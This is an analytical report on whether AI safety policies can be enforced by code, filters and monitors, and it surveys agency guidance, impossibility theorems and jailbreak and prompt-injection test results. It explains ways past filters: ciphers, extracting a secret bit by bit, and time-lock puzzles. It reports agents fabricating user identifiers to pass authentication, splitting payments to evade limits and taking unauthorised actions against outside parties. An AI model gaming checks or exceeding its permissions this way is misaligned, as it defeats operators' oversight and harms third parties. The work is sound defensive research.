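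The agencies advise operators to give an agent only the access it needs for its task and to revoke it afterwards. They recommend that a central service check the agent's identity and permissions for each request. The agent should not be able to change its own privileges or write to its own logs. Most of these rules concern access, so ordinary code can enforce them. An operator that follows them can often guarantee that an agent will not reach a particular file or program.

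The agencies want a person to approve high-impact actions before an agent takes them. Their examples are resetting a system, sending data out of a network and deleting critical records. The system's designers or operators should decide which actions need approval, because an agent could classify a dangerous action as routine. Code can guarantee that a payment waits until somebody approves it, but that person may still approve the wrong payment.

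The guidance does not set an acceptable failure rate for any of this. The agencies explain that existing evaluations of agents can miss critical security problems, which makes it nearly impossible to validate an agent's security reliably. This is a good reason to focus on limiting what agents can access.

The agencies also advise against giving an agent broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems. They recommend considering simpler solutions first, including whether a repetitive task needs doing at all. Their advice to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks is hard to reconcile with other parts of their guidance. They acknowledge that agents already support critical work in infrastructure and defence, and they recommend expanding an agent's access in stages as its operator gains experience. Approval for high-impact actions would also matter little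 if every operator kept to low-risk tasks. The most sensible reading is that operators should start with low-risk tasks and need strong reasons to go further.

### Equipment that acts on the physical world

Operational technology is the computing that controls physical equipment, such as pumps, furnaces and power lines. In December 2025, US agencies and their partners published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, guidance on using AI with these systems. According to ExecutiveGov's *NSA Outlines Zero Trust Model for Operational Technology*, the guidance warned operators that AI tools create new routes of attack.

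The December guidance advises operators not to rely on language models for safety decisions, since the models may not be reliable enough. It also recommends keeping people involved and making sure equipment can keep running safely if the AI fails. A water company could still let a model analyze sensor readings and suggest how much chlorine to add. A conventional controller with a fixed upper limit would set the dose, and an engineer could run the plant without the model.

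For safety decisions, the agencies advise the operator to give the decision to something other than the model. They don't ask for a guarantee that the model will decide correctly, or set an error rate it must achieve. The EU takes a different approach to the same plant. If the model acts as a safety component in the water supply, Annex III makes it high-risk, and its provider may sell it after meeting the Act's requirements.

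### When an agent acts without instructions

On 16 October 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), National Security Agency and Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published ten voluntary practices for handling incidents while companies train and evaluate highly capable agents. Their document calls AI "super intelligence" because a recent executive order told agencies to use that term, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*.

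The document introduces the term "SI control incident". According to the National Law Review, the term covers "significant uninstructed actions that compromise explicit or implicit policies, controls, or security measures" set by the operator to limit the agent's task or keep it under human oversight. Unlike an ordinary cybersecurity incident, in which a computer system is the target, a control incident originates with the AI system. An agent can cause one without hacking anything, for example by making an unauthorised payment or moving machinery without permission.

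An action is "uninstructed" only if neither the operator nor an attacker told the agent to take it. Suppose the construction company's agent splits an oversized bill into small payments to get around a limit. This is a control incident if the agent did it because a manager asked it to clear all invoices by Friday. If a criminal hid the idea in an email, the agencies treat the action as instructed, and the incident is an attack. The company loses the money either way, and it may need to read thousands of emails to find out which happened.

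The distinction can help engineers, because the two cases may need different repairs. After the first, they should examine the model's training and behaviour as well as the payment limit. After the second, they should also stop strangers' text from influencing payments. But the monitor can stop both attempts regardless of where the idea came from, so the distinction shouldn't affect which payments it blocks.

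The practices are mostly processes. Companies should restrict agents' access and network connections, monitor them closely, and be able to shut them down quickly. Companies should start or resume work only when senior leaders are satisfied with the risk, so each company decides how much risk is acceptable. After an incident, they should check that the improved controls would have caught it, perhaps by replaying what the agent did. The agencies also tell companies to expect that agents "will frequently locate and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities". This assumption is stricter than most businesses make about their software, but it is sensible for people who test the most capable models.

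The main criticism of the document is that it is written mainly for companies that train or evaluate agents, rather than for the organisations that rogue agents harm. In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an executive at the security company Mitiga counts roughly 30 reports of unauthorised actions that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed between July and October 2026. About half involved outside parties, including an Australian government health portal, and none of these victims was training or evaluating agents when the agents reached them. The executive also objects that the document's definition leaves out prompt injection, and that the monitoring it recommends does not cover the accounts and access tokens through which an agent acts on other people's systems.

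The criticism is partly right, though it comes from someone whose company sells security services. The document does provide for victims, since companies are asked to notify them and share timelines and transcripts. But it gives victims little help in detecting an intrusion themselves, and a notice can come too late to be useful. According to TechRadar, OpenAI told Australia about its breach 84 days afterwards, while many organisations keep their logs for only 90 days. NIST may fill some of the gaps. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that NIST plans to update its general guidance on incidents and is considering a separate part on misuse, malfunctions and other unintended actions.

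The practices are voluntary, but the National Law Review predicts that they will become a benchmark for whether a company behaved reasonably, and that the new definitions will appear in contracts, insurance forms and lawsuits. A company that ignored the practices might therefore have to justify that choice in court, even though ignoring them is not illegal.

### Writing a duty that someone can test

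Words such as "appropriate" and "acceptable" let one law cover many products, but engineers cannot test a system against them. "Never" is clearer, but a company often cannot guarantee that its system will never break a rule that depends on meaning. Amer and colleagues would therefore replace "never" with a tolerated error rate for a stated pattern of use and a stated adversary. They also want the rule to name who reviews the mistakes.

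Suppose a regulator tells a pharmacy chain that its chatbot "must not give dangerous advice about medicines". The chatbot gives a million answers a year, and before it answers it reads product reviews that anyone can post. With invented figures, the regulator could rewrite the duty like this:

1. An answer is dangerous if at least two of three independent pharmacists judge that following it would probably cause serious injury.
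2. In ordinary use, measured on a random sample of the previous three months' answers, no more than one answer in 10,000 may be dangerous.
3. If a stranger who can post reviews, but has no other access, spends a week trying to make the chatbot endanger other customers, he may have no more than a one in 100 chance of success.
4. The chatbot may refuse no more than 2 per cent of the questions that a pharmacist would safely answer.
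5. The chain's chief pharmacist must review every reported error within a day and may suspend the service.

The fourth clause is meant to stop the chain from meeting the second and third by refusing nearly everything. A customer who cannot find out that two medicines are dangerous together may be seriously harmed.

The chain can now work out how much work it would take to show compliance. To be 95 per cent confident of meeting the second clause, it would need a random sample of about 30,000 answers with no dangerous ones. If three pharmacists each spent a minute on every answer, the review would take 1,500 hours of their time. For the chatbot to have a good chance of passing, its rate of dangerous answers would also have to be well below the limit.

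The third clause is harder to test. For the same confidence, 299 skilled testers would each have to try for a week and fail, which is nearly six years of work for one person. The chain would do better to keep reviews out of the chatbot's input. Ordinary code can enforce that, and a stranger who can only post reviews would then have no way to influence an answer. The regulator could replace the third clause with a rule that no review text may reach the model, and could reasonably write "never" in this one rule.

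One objection is that a published tolerance legitimises harm. A limit of one dangerous answer in 10,000 would allow this chatbot up to 100 a year. The chain might treat that figure as an allowance and stop improving the chatbot once the count fell below it. A customer injured by the chatbot might hear that her injury was within the permitted limit. People also expect some rules to be absolute, and they would be justifiably angry at a regulator who announced an acceptable number of poisonings.

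Part of the answer is that the original wording would not have prevented those injuries. If the chatbot gives 100 dangerous answers a year, it does so whether or not the regulator publishes a figure, and without a figure the chain may never count them. Amer and colleagues also argue that people who consider any possibility of an unsafe outcome intolerable must be equally concerned about the dangers of withholding information.

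These replies don't remove the risk that the chain will use the figure as an excuse. The regulator can reduce that risk by stating that the limit only determines when the chain must suspend the chatbot. The chain would still have to correct every fault it found and compensate anyone it injured, even if the chatbot gave only one dangerous answer that year. The regulator could also lower the limit as the technology improves, and keep an absolute ban on deliberately endangering customers. The people who run the chain can obey that ban even though nobody can guarantee that every answer the chatbot gives is safe.

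## Whether the policy can be written as a rule a machine can check

Safety engineers, security specialists, frontier developers and lawmakers can reach different conclusions about the same deployment. Much of their disagreement is about whether a machine can check the policy, how well filters hold up against attackers, and the drawbacks and assumptions of enforcement outside the model. An operator should start with the first question, because code can enforce a policy only if it can check whether the policy is being followed.

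Suppose an investment bank gives its staff an AI assistant that answers questions and writes small programs, which the bank's computers run. The bank sets two rules: the assistant must never reveal which company a client plans to buy, and its programs must never delete trading records. Code that only reads the assistant's output will struggle to enforce either rule, even though both sound precise.

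In a 2023 paper, Glukhov and colleagues distinguish rules about patterns from rules about meaning. Code can easily check for a pattern, such as the name "Harrow Foods". A rule about meaning also covers every other way of conveying the same thing, such as "the soup company in Leeds". They give two arguments that no filter can reliably enforce rules about meaning, and a third that applies to both kinds of rule.

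### Programs, ciphers and harmless pieces

A program's meaning is what it does when it runs. The bank's assistant could write a program that tests the even numbers from 4 upwards and deletes the trading records if it finds one that is not the sum of two prime numbers. Goldbach's conjecture is that no such number exists, but nobody has proved it, so nobody can currently say whether the program would ever delete anything. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) gives a similar example, in which the program opens a safe.

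Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that whether a program will eventually finish is undecidable, meaning that no method can determine it for every program. In 1953 Henry Rice extended this result to every question about what programs compute, unless the answer is the same for all programs. For example, any computation that leaves the records alone can be put in a program that runs it and then deletes the records. That program does harm only if the computation finishes, so a filter that could always distinguish harmful programs from harmless ones could also be used to determine which computations finish, which Turing proved impossible. Glukhov and colleagues conclude that no filter can correctly sort every program a model might write.

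Rice's theorem assumes unlimited memory, which no real computer has. Glukhov and colleagues accept that it therefore doesn't strictly apply in practice, so they add an argument for outputs of limited length. This argument assumes that the model can apply any reversible cipher a user describes, and that the user may know how to reverse the cipher while the filter doesn't know which cipher was chosen. An encrypted secret counts as forbidden if the recipient can decode it.

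Some cipher turns a forbidden sentence, such as "The client is buying Harrow Foods", into a permitted one, such as "The meeting is at noon". A filter cannot distinguish the ordinary sentence about a meeting from the encoded secret, so it has to block the sentence. The same reasoning applies to every other permitted sentence, so the filter has to block everything unless nothing is forbidden. Formally, if Σⁿ is the set of all outputs up to length *n*, and *P* is the set of permitted outputs, then *P* must be either empty or the whole of Σⁿ.

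This argument applies only to filters that read just the output. A filter that also reads the request may notice that the user has described a cipher, and Glukhov and colleagues agree that their proof doesn't rule out such a filter. However, the user can describe the cipher as a program, and then the filter has to work out what the program does.

Their remaining argument applies even to rules about patterns. A user can ask for several permitted things in separate conversations and combine the answers himself, so that no single answer breaks a rule. In the most extreme case, the model may reply only "yes" or "no", and the user asks for a forbidden text one binary digit at a time. If the bank's client could be buying any of 1,000 companies, an employee could identify the target with ten well-chosen questions, because ten answers can distinguish 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possibilities. He might ask whether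 the target has its head office in Europe, or more than 5,000 staff.

Glukhov and colleagues say this method won't always be practical. The user has to know how the pieces fit together, and somebody who knows that may not need the model. Operators therefore have to assess the danger case by case. It is serious at the bank, where anyone can think of questions that narrow down a list of companies.

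### Limiting what permitted answers reveal

If harmless answers can add up to a secret, it may be better to measure how much people learn than to judge each answer separately. *Breach By A Thousand Leaks* (Glukhov, Han and colleagues, 2024) proposes such a measure. If someone gives the correct answer to a forbidden question a probability of *p*₀ before using the model and *p*₁ afterwards, the leak is *p*₁ log(*p*₁/*p*₀).

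For example, one trader's confidence that the target is Harrow Foods might rise from 10 to 90 per cent, while another's rises from 0.1 to 0.9 per cent. Both traders are nine times as confident as before, but only the first knows enough to bet on the company's shares. The first leak is about 2.85 bits and the second about 0.03 bits. They differ because the formula multiplies by the final level of confidence.

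An operator could then set a limit, ε, on the expected leak from each answer. Over *k* answers the total would be at most *k*ε, plus an allowance for answers that reveal more together than separately. The paper proves that a model can stay within such a limit by withholding answers at random. If the most revealing question would leak an expected 2 bits and the bank permits 0.1 bits per answer, the assistant may answer only one question in 20, so honest employees would also lose 95 per cent of their answers. The paper also proves a limit on how much honest users can learn from any mechanism that restricts leaks this way. That limit is tightest when what they want to know overlaps with what is forbidden.

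The bank would find this hard to apply because it would need to know the most that any answer could reveal to anyone it is worried about. Telling the assistant to keep the secret isn't a solution either. *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* (2026) found that even when a model refuses to reveal a secret in its input, its harmless answers carry some information about the secret. The bank would do better to keep documents about the purchase out of the assistant's reach. Ordinary code can enforce that rule, but the assistant will then be of little use to the team working on the purchase.

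### Which policies have an exact guard

A guard is exact if it blocks every forbidden text and nothing else. Let *B* be the set of forbidden texts, and suppose the model can produce every finite text. Amer and colleagues show in their first theorem that an exact guard exists if and only if *B* is decidable, meaning that some program, given any text, finishes and correctly reports whether the text is in *B*.

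If *B* is decidable, the guard can be exact by running the deciding program on each output and blocking any output in *B*.

Now suppose instead that we have an exact guard *F* and want to decide whether some text *w* is in *B*. The guard takes a prompt and an output, so we first need a prompt that can lead to *w*. Write *G*(*u*, *r*) for the model's output when the prompt is *u* and its random choices are *r*. We try all pairs (*u*, *r*) in a fixed order until we find one with *G*(*u*, *r*) = *w*. This search always ends, because the model can produce every text. We then run *F* on *u* and *w*. Since *F* is exact, it blocks *w* exactly when *w* is in *B*, so *B* is decidable.

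If *B* is undecidable, every guard is wrong about infinitely many texts. If a guard were wrong about only finitely many, adding a list of corrections would make it exact, which is impossible. So a guard that blocks everything forbidden must also block infinitely many permitted texts. Using a more capable language model as the guard doesn't remove this limit, since the theorem covers any guard a computer can run.

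Writing more rules does not solve the problem either. Pérez-Acle proves that any checkable list of approved programs that contains no harmful ones leaves out some harmless program, and that if the list takes *n* bits to write down, the missing program is only about *n* bits long.

Amer and colleagues' proof that harmful advice is undecidable applies only to an imaginary reader who carries out any program written into a message exactly, with unlimited time and memory. They add that it is "not a theorem about persuasion", because people don't follow instructions that way. The more immediate problem is that nobody has defined which messages are harmful, so a guard has no set *B* to enforce.

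### Stopping an action instead of predicting it

The bank's rule on trading records is different because a monitor can stop a deletion just before it happens. Amer and colleagues' second theorem is that an exact monitor exists if and only if Bad, the set of forbidden sequences of actions, is decidable. Once a sequence is in Bad, it stays forbidden whatever the program does next. When a program has performed the sequence *s* and is about to perform the action *a*, the monitor has to determine whether *sa*, the sequence followed by the action, is in Bad.

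The monitor can easily enforce a ban on listed actions by comparing each action with the list before it runs and stopping the program if there is a match. It can let the program that tests even numbers run for years, and will interrupt only if the program finds its number and tries to delete the records. A guard that reads the program beforehand would have to determine whether that will ever happen. Rice's theorem is an obstacle for the guard because a program may calculate for any length of time before it acts, but the monitor never has to predict the result of the calculation.

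Monitors can enforce prohibitions in this way, but not every duty. *What Can Be Enforced?* gives the example of a rule that a confirmation must eventually follow every payment. When the agent tries to pay, the monitor can't predict whether the confirmation will come. Blocking the payment may stop an agent that would have followed the rule, but the monitor can't reverse a payment it has allowed. An operator can avoid this problem by requiring the confirmation before the payment.

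Keeping the rules simple also helps. The same paper shows that once a rule language includes two counters that can go down as well as up, no general method can determine whether a policy restricts anything. For simpler rules, such as spending caps and withdrawn permissions, a program can determine this, so an engineer can check that a new rule restricts something.

A monitor that can detect and stop every action still blocks only the commands on its list. If the bank's list contains only "delete", a program could overwrite every record with zeros and the monitor would not stop it. The bank should instead ban every command that changes an existing record.

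### What the theorems leave possible

These theorems do not show that operators can never have a guarantee about what a program or message will do. But the fact that real computers are finite is not a reason to dismiss the theorems.

Real language models have a maximum output length, so they can produce only finitely many outputs, and an exact guard could in principle look up each one in a table. But with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (words or word fragments), there are about 10⁴⁶⁹⁹ possible outputs of 1,000 tokens, far too many to list. Amer and colleagues point out that some policies will have exact guards that need far less computation, but that no general method can produce the right guard for every maximum length if the policy is undecidable for outputs of unlimited length.

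*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) examines how much computation a filter needs. It uses time-lock puzzles, which are encrypted messages that anyone can create quickly but that take a set amount of computing time to open. An attacker puts a harmful request in such a puzzle and hides the puzzle in the word choices of an ordinary-looking prompt. The model has time to open the puzzle and obey the request, but a filter that runs significantly faster than the model cannot distinguish the prompt from an innocent one.

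This proof relies on unproven but widely accepted cryptographic assumptions, and it concerns a model built to behave this way. Ball and colleagues acknowledge that the model may be contrived, but note that weaknesses that once looked artificial later led to real thefts. Their result gives operators a reason not to promise that a filter that uses little compute will catch every harmful prompt, but it doesn't show that filters usually fail on the models people use.

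The theorems also set no minimum for a guard's average error. Suppose a few thousand different answers make up almost all of an assistant's ordinary use. A guard that passed only the permitted answers among them would never pass a forbidden answer and would hardly ever block a permitted one. Somebody would still have to decide which answers are permitted, and a low average error offers little protection when attackers choose the inputs. Pérez-Acle ran simulations on 2.2 million random programs and on programs designed to defeat the checker, and found that the impossibility comes from adversarial programs, not typical ones. This is much more encouraging for a bank worried about accidents than for one worried about thieves.

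An operator can guarantee compliance with a sound guard, one that blocks every forbidden output, even if it also blocks some permitted ones. Pérez-Acle describes a gatekeeper that uses a checkable list containing every program it must run and none that it must refuse. The gatekeeper can reject any program not on the list without classifying it.

The bank could, for instance, accept only programs in which every loop repeats a fixed number of times. Every such program finishes, so the bank can run each one on a copy of its records and see whether anything disappears. This may be slow, since Pérez-Acle proves that although a time limit makes every rule checkable, a checker that is always right must run for nearly the whole limit on some programs. The bank would also have to reject any useful program that needs an open-ended loop, though that may not matter if the programs only produce weekly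 reports.

### How many rules code can enforce

The theorems don't establish how many of the rules that companies want are checkable. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety*, an April 2026 study from Carnegie Mellon University, offers some evidence. The researchers reviewed 80 benchmarks for the security and safety of agents and found only seven with verifiable requirements. Five of these had rules for the agent as a whole, and the other two had rules for individual tasks. The five with agent-wide rules all concerned specialised agents, for which engineers can list the tools and likely problems in advance.

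They chose two of these five: τ²-Bench, which tests an airline's customer-service agent, and CAR-bench, which tests a voice assistant in a car. To include a medical example, they added MedAgentBench, which tests an assistant for patients' records, and created a safety policy for it. They then set aside statements in each policy that weren't requirements on the agent's behaviour, and judged whether ordinary code could enforce the rest.

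| Benchmark | Agent's job | Requirements | Enforceable by code |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-Bench | Airline customer service | 51 | 42 (82%) |
| CAR-bench | Voice assistant in a car | 18 | 17 (94%) |
| MedAgentBench | Medical records | 57 | 34 (60%) |
| All three | | 126 | 93 (74%) |

Simple checks were enough for 88 of the 93 enforceable requirements. Most examined the details of a tool call before it ran, for example to make sure that a passenger owned the ticket she wanted to cancel. Others required a fixed format, a confirmation from the user or a prewritten reply. The other five requirements, all medical, needed more advanced methods that control the order of actions or track where information goes.

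Of the 33 requirements that code couldn't enforce, some concerned the agent's tone, such as staying neutral. Others barred it from inventing information or required it to follow a procedure, such as asking for a passenger's details before asking about the trip. The rest required common sense. The researchers point out that engineers can sometimes make such a rule enforceable by redesigning the system. An airline could have one agent collect the passenger's details, and start a second agent to discuss the trip only after the first had finished.

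They also tested the agents with and without the code. Without it, agents broke enforceable rules in 20 to 78 per cent of tasks, depending on the model and the benchmark, even though their instructions contained the rules. With the code, they broke none, but this was inevitable because the researchers counted only violations that the code blocks. The more informative result is that the agents didn't complete fewer tasks with the code. The success rate of OpenAI's GPT-5 rose from 59 to 72 per cent on the car tasks and from 68 to 70 per cent on the airline tasks, although the airline result could be due to chance. The researchers suggest that when the code blocked an action, its error message helped the agent find a permitted way to do the task.

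The medical figure is the least reliable. A language model wrote 50 of the 88 statements in the original medical policy. The other 38 came from an automated hazard analysis, which used a language model to list what could go wrong and produced 5,138 candidate requirements. The researchers then sampled and merged these. No doctor or safety engineer judged whether the final list covered the worst dangers, so it could have omitted something as important as the clinic's weekly limit on methotrexate. The researchers also couldn't write checks for ten of the 34 enforceable requirements because they lacked medical knowledge, such as which units to use for each drug.

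Overall, 74 per cent of the requirements were enforceable. The share would be 86 per cent without the medical benchmark, whose automated policy lowered the figure. A hospital's own policy might give a very different result. The researchers consider 74 per cent a cautious estimate, because other engineers might find ways to enforce more of the rules. That is a fair description of these 126 requirements, but it doesn't mean that code can enforce three-quarters of all safety policies, because the two policies that the researchers didn't create came from the small minority of benchmarks that already had verifiable rules.

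The percentage also gives every requirement equal weight. An airline could enforce nine rules out of ten and still be ruined by a violation of the tenth. An operator would do better to list the losses it couldn't survive and check whether code can prevent them.

### Rewriting a rule about compensation

One of the airline's rules in τ²-Bench is "Do not proactively offer compensation unless the user explicitly asks for it." The researchers classed it as unenforceable because somebody has to judge what counts as asking. A passenger who writes "I expect you to make this right" might want money or just an apology.

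One suggested version that code can check would block the agent's compensation tool until the customer sends a reply that exactly matches the word "compensation". This settles what counts as asking, but it doesn't quite do what the airline wanted. A passenger who writes "Please pay for my ruined holiday" has clearly asked for money, yet the tool stays blocked. The agent could also tell every passenger to type "compensation". The airline wanted to prevent such offers, but the code would allow every payment.

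Agents do exploit such gaps between a rule and its purpose. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of ways to control agents, reports that agents made up user identifiers to get past authentication checks in tests on τ-Bench, the predecessor of τ²-Bench.

The airline could write a better rule by starting from its purpose. If it mainly wants to limit spending, it doesn't matter much who mentions compensation first. The code could release a payment only if the airline's records show that the flight was at least three hours late, the passenger was on board, and nobody has already paid her for that delay. The code could also limit each payment to $100. If 10,000 passengers a year are delayed that long, the agent can't pay out more than $1 million a year. This guarantee holds if the records are right and the agent has no other way to send money.

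Under the new rule, the agent might still offer $100 to every delayed passenger, including thousands who would never have asked, which could cost the airline the full $1 million. A passenger who had to spend $400 on a hotel can't get that amount from the agent, however good her claim. The airline could let her appeal to a member of staff, but would then depend on that person's judgement.

The rule also controls only payments, so the agent could still promise a passenger $5,000 in a message, and the airline might have to honour that promise. The Carnegie Mellon researchers cite Air Canada, which had to pay a customer after its chatbot misled him. Code could check messages for dollar signs and numbers, but it would miss "we'll cover everything you spent". The airline could restrict the agent to prewritten messages, but then the agent couldn't answer unusual questions. If the agent writes freely,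 the airline needs a filter to look for false promises, and the filter will miss some.

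## How filters hold up against attackers, and what testing can show

Code can't recognise every false promise the airline's agent might make, so the airline has to rely on a filter. Many other operators have to do the same, and they need to know how hard their filters are to beat. Developers have made some filters far stronger since 2024, but skilled testers still get past them, and many systems remain poorly defended. Operators also learn little from ordinary testing about how their own filters would hold up against a determined attacker.

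### How long an expert needs

The UK AI Security Institute employs specialists who attack AI systems, often in partnership with the developers. They look for a universal jailbreak, a method that works on a wide range of forbidden requests and gets answers nearly as accurate as an unprotected model's. The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, covers two years of research on more than 30 models. The institute found a universal jailbreak for every system whose safeguards it tested.

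Some of these took much longer to find than others. The institute tried to get help with biological misuse from two leading systems released six months apart. An expert got past the first system's safeguards in 10 minutes using a publicly known weakness. The second took more than seven hours, about 40 times as long, and required a new method. The institute expects that a novice would need far longer. However, it measured only how often the models complied, so the result doesn't show that their answers were accurate or that a novice could have used them.

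Biological misuse is also one of the best-defended subjects. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) puts the time needed to find a jailbreak at five hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content. Some developers have built extra monitoring for biology alone. A strict filter is also easier to justify on a subject that few people have an innocent reason to ask about. The institute found that even on well-defended subjects, some models answered certain forbidden requests without a jailbreak.

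Protection varies just as much between companies. Some recent systems were broken by simple jailbreaks that anyone could look up, while others kept specialists busy for many hours. Models with published weights are the hardest to protect, because anyone who downloads one can cheaply remove its refusal training and switch off its filters, and the developer can't repair the copies. Davies estimates that these models are 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones.

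The institute compared models' scores on a difficult science test with their resistance to attacks from a public competition, and found that capability accounted for less than 10 per cent of the variation in resistance. It concluded that the strength of a safeguard depends mostly on how much work the developer puts into it. An operator therefore can't assume that a newer model will be safer. Zvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a commentary on a system card (a developer's published report on a new model's tests), quotes OpenAI's admission that both models had become worse at resisting jailbreaks. OpenAI responded by changing which high-risk requests they refuse.

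### Anthropic's classifiers

Anthropic has published unusually detailed tests of one kind of filter. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company first wrote a "constitution", a list in ordinary language of what the filter should permit and forbid. For example, the filter should let a model explain school chemistry but not how to purify restricted chemicals. A language model used the list to write thousands of sample requests and answers, and Anthropic trained two classifiers on them. One checks the user's request, and the other checks the answer as the model writes it and can cut it off partway through.

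Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, which had to get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In more than 3,000 hours of attempts, nobody got all ten answers in even half the detail that an unprotected model would give. Nobody got more than six answers with a level of detail similar to the unprotected model's. One participant seemed to have succeeded, but the cause was a fault in the software around the classifier. An operator therefore needs to test the whole installation, including the software that acts on the classifier's output.

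The prototype also refused many harmless requests. Anthropic then trained a more practical version, which refused an extra 0.38 per cent of ordinary requests and increased the computation needed to run the model by 23.7 per cent. In automated tests, a model with these classifiers refused over 95 per cent of jailbreak attempts, compared with 14 per cent without them. The 3,000 hours of human attacks were on the prototype, so quoting them alongside the later version's 0.38 per cent refusal rate would wrongly suggest that both figures describe the same system.

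The two-classifier design did worse in later testing. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that attackers found 13 serious weaknesses in about 695,000 attempts. A weakness counted as serious if it produced reasonably detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions. Four of the 13 worked on all eight questions, and attackers needed an average of 27 hours to find one of these four.

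Anthropic's new design judges each answer together with the request that led to it. To save money, it first runs a linear probe, a simple calculation on numbers the model already produced while writing. The probe sends the most suspicious conversations, about 5.5 per cent of the total, to a separate classifier, and the system combines the two scores. Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe and the classifier agree less closely with each other than two ordinary classifiers do, which is encouraging for a layered defence.

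The new system costs about 3.5 per cent as much to run as the earlier pair of classifiers. In a month-long trial on real traffic, it flagged only 0.05 per cent of requests. In an estimated 1,736 hours and about 198,000 attempts, attackers found one serious weakness in it. The weakness took 30 hours to find, and exploiting it didn't work on all eight questions.

The savings are clear, but the evidence that the new system is harder to break is weaker than it looks. If the new system were only as strong as the old one, we would expect 198,000 attempts to uncover about 3.7 serious weaknesses, but there would still be about a 12 per cent chance of finding one or none if the discoveries were independent. Cunningham and colleagues also have evidence for the new design from about 7,000 recorded conversations in which people tried to get forbidden answers. The probe and the classifier together caught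 substantially more than either did alone.

An attack that gets past a filter may also make the model's answers worse. Cunningham and colleagues applied two attacks to a model taking a hard science test, and its score fell from 74 per cent to 49 per cent with one and 32 per cent with the other. That loss could be decisive for a novice who can't tell a right answer from a wrong one. But the difference between the two attacks suggests that someone may find another that reduces accuracy less.

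Filters also inconvenience honest users, to a degree that changes with each release. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) says that Fable 5's safeguards were tuned cautiously and sometimes caught harmless requests, although on average they were triggered in less than 5 per cent of sessions. This figure isn't comparable with the 0.05 per cent, because it counts whole sessions and the safeguards also cover cybersecurity. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that by November 2026, Fable 5.2 blocked about 55 per cent fewer requests than its predecessor, Fable 5.1. Anthropic says that the newer model's safeguards are just as robust and, if so, many of the earlier refusals added no protection.

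### How often prompt injection works

Jailbreak tests measure what a user can get from a model. The operator of an agent that reads strangers' messages also needs to know how often prompt injections succeed. Several developers now measure this, and Gray Swan, a security company, runs tests that allow some comparison between developers. The figures below come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, Schneier's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026), iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, and two VentureBeat articles.

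| Model | Test | Attempts | Attacker's success rate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Gray Swan benchmark | 1 / 10 / 100 | 4.7% / 33.6% / 63% | The Decoder |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Restricted coding environment, no added safeguards | 200 | 0% | VentureBeat |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Operating a computer through its screen, with safeguards | 200 | 57.1% | VentureBeat |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Web browser, without / with safeguards | 1 | 31.5% / 0.5% | VentureBeat |
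| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan benchmark | 1 / 15 | 0.2% / 2.0% | Schneier |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Same benchmark as Opus 5 | 15 | 20.0% | Schneier |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Gray Swan's public tracker | 15 | 2.3% | iAfrica |
| Nemotron 3.5 Super VL | Gray Swan's public tracker | 15 | 94.3% | iAfrica |

The best agents have improved. On the benchmark that Schneier describes, attackers given 15 attempts succeeded 5.5 per cent of the time against Opus 4.8 and 2.0 per cent against Opus 5, which came out about two months later. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack worked on Opus 5's browser agent in 129 test scenarios. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, the model did as well or better on every prompt-injection test the company reported.

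But Opus 4.6's resistance to attacks depended heavily on the setting. It resisted every attack in a restricted coding environment, yet attacks succeeded more than half the time when it operated a computer through its screen. A company that read only the first result might give the agent a job it was badly suited for.

The number of attempts also matters, and the single-attempt success rate isn't enough to predict its effect. Attacks on Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7 per cent of the time with one attempt, 33.6 per cent within 10 and 63 per cent within 100. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, the last two figures would be 38 and 99 per cent. The likeliest explanation is that some tasks in the test were easy to attack and others were very hard. An operator whose agent mostly does tasks that are easy to attack could therefore suffer successful attacks far more often than the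 average.

A model that resists instructions from strangers may also still comply with malicious requests from its users. In tests without its usual additional safeguards, Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests less often than any other model Anthropic evaluated. The construction company would benefit from the model's resistance to hidden instructions in suppliers' emails, but should not expect the same protection against a dishonest clerk.

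### Why the figures are hard to compare

Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2026), from Anthropic and ETH Zurich, argue in *Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress* that nobody can reliably measure progress in this field. They compare research on language models with earlier work on programs that label pictures, where researchers could define an attack exactly but still have not solved the problem after ten years. An attacker could change each pixel by only a small amount, and succeeded if the program then labelled a cat as something else.

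Nobody has an equally exact definition of a harmful answer. Researchers usually ask another language model to judge, and some of these judges count anything except a refusal as a successful attack, even if the answer is useless. But if a company's filter resembles the judge that scores it, both may miss the same harmful answers, which would give the filter a nearly perfect score. Prompt injection is often easier to score, because a tester can check whether the agent sent a forbidden email.

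Weak attacks can make any defence look strong. Researchers testing image classifiers had automatic methods that reliably found worst-case inputs. Language models are harder to test because attackers can write anything, over any number of messages, and people still find better attacks than programs do. A low attack success rate may therefore mean only that the testers lacked skill or time, as Anderson observed about tiger teams in 1972.

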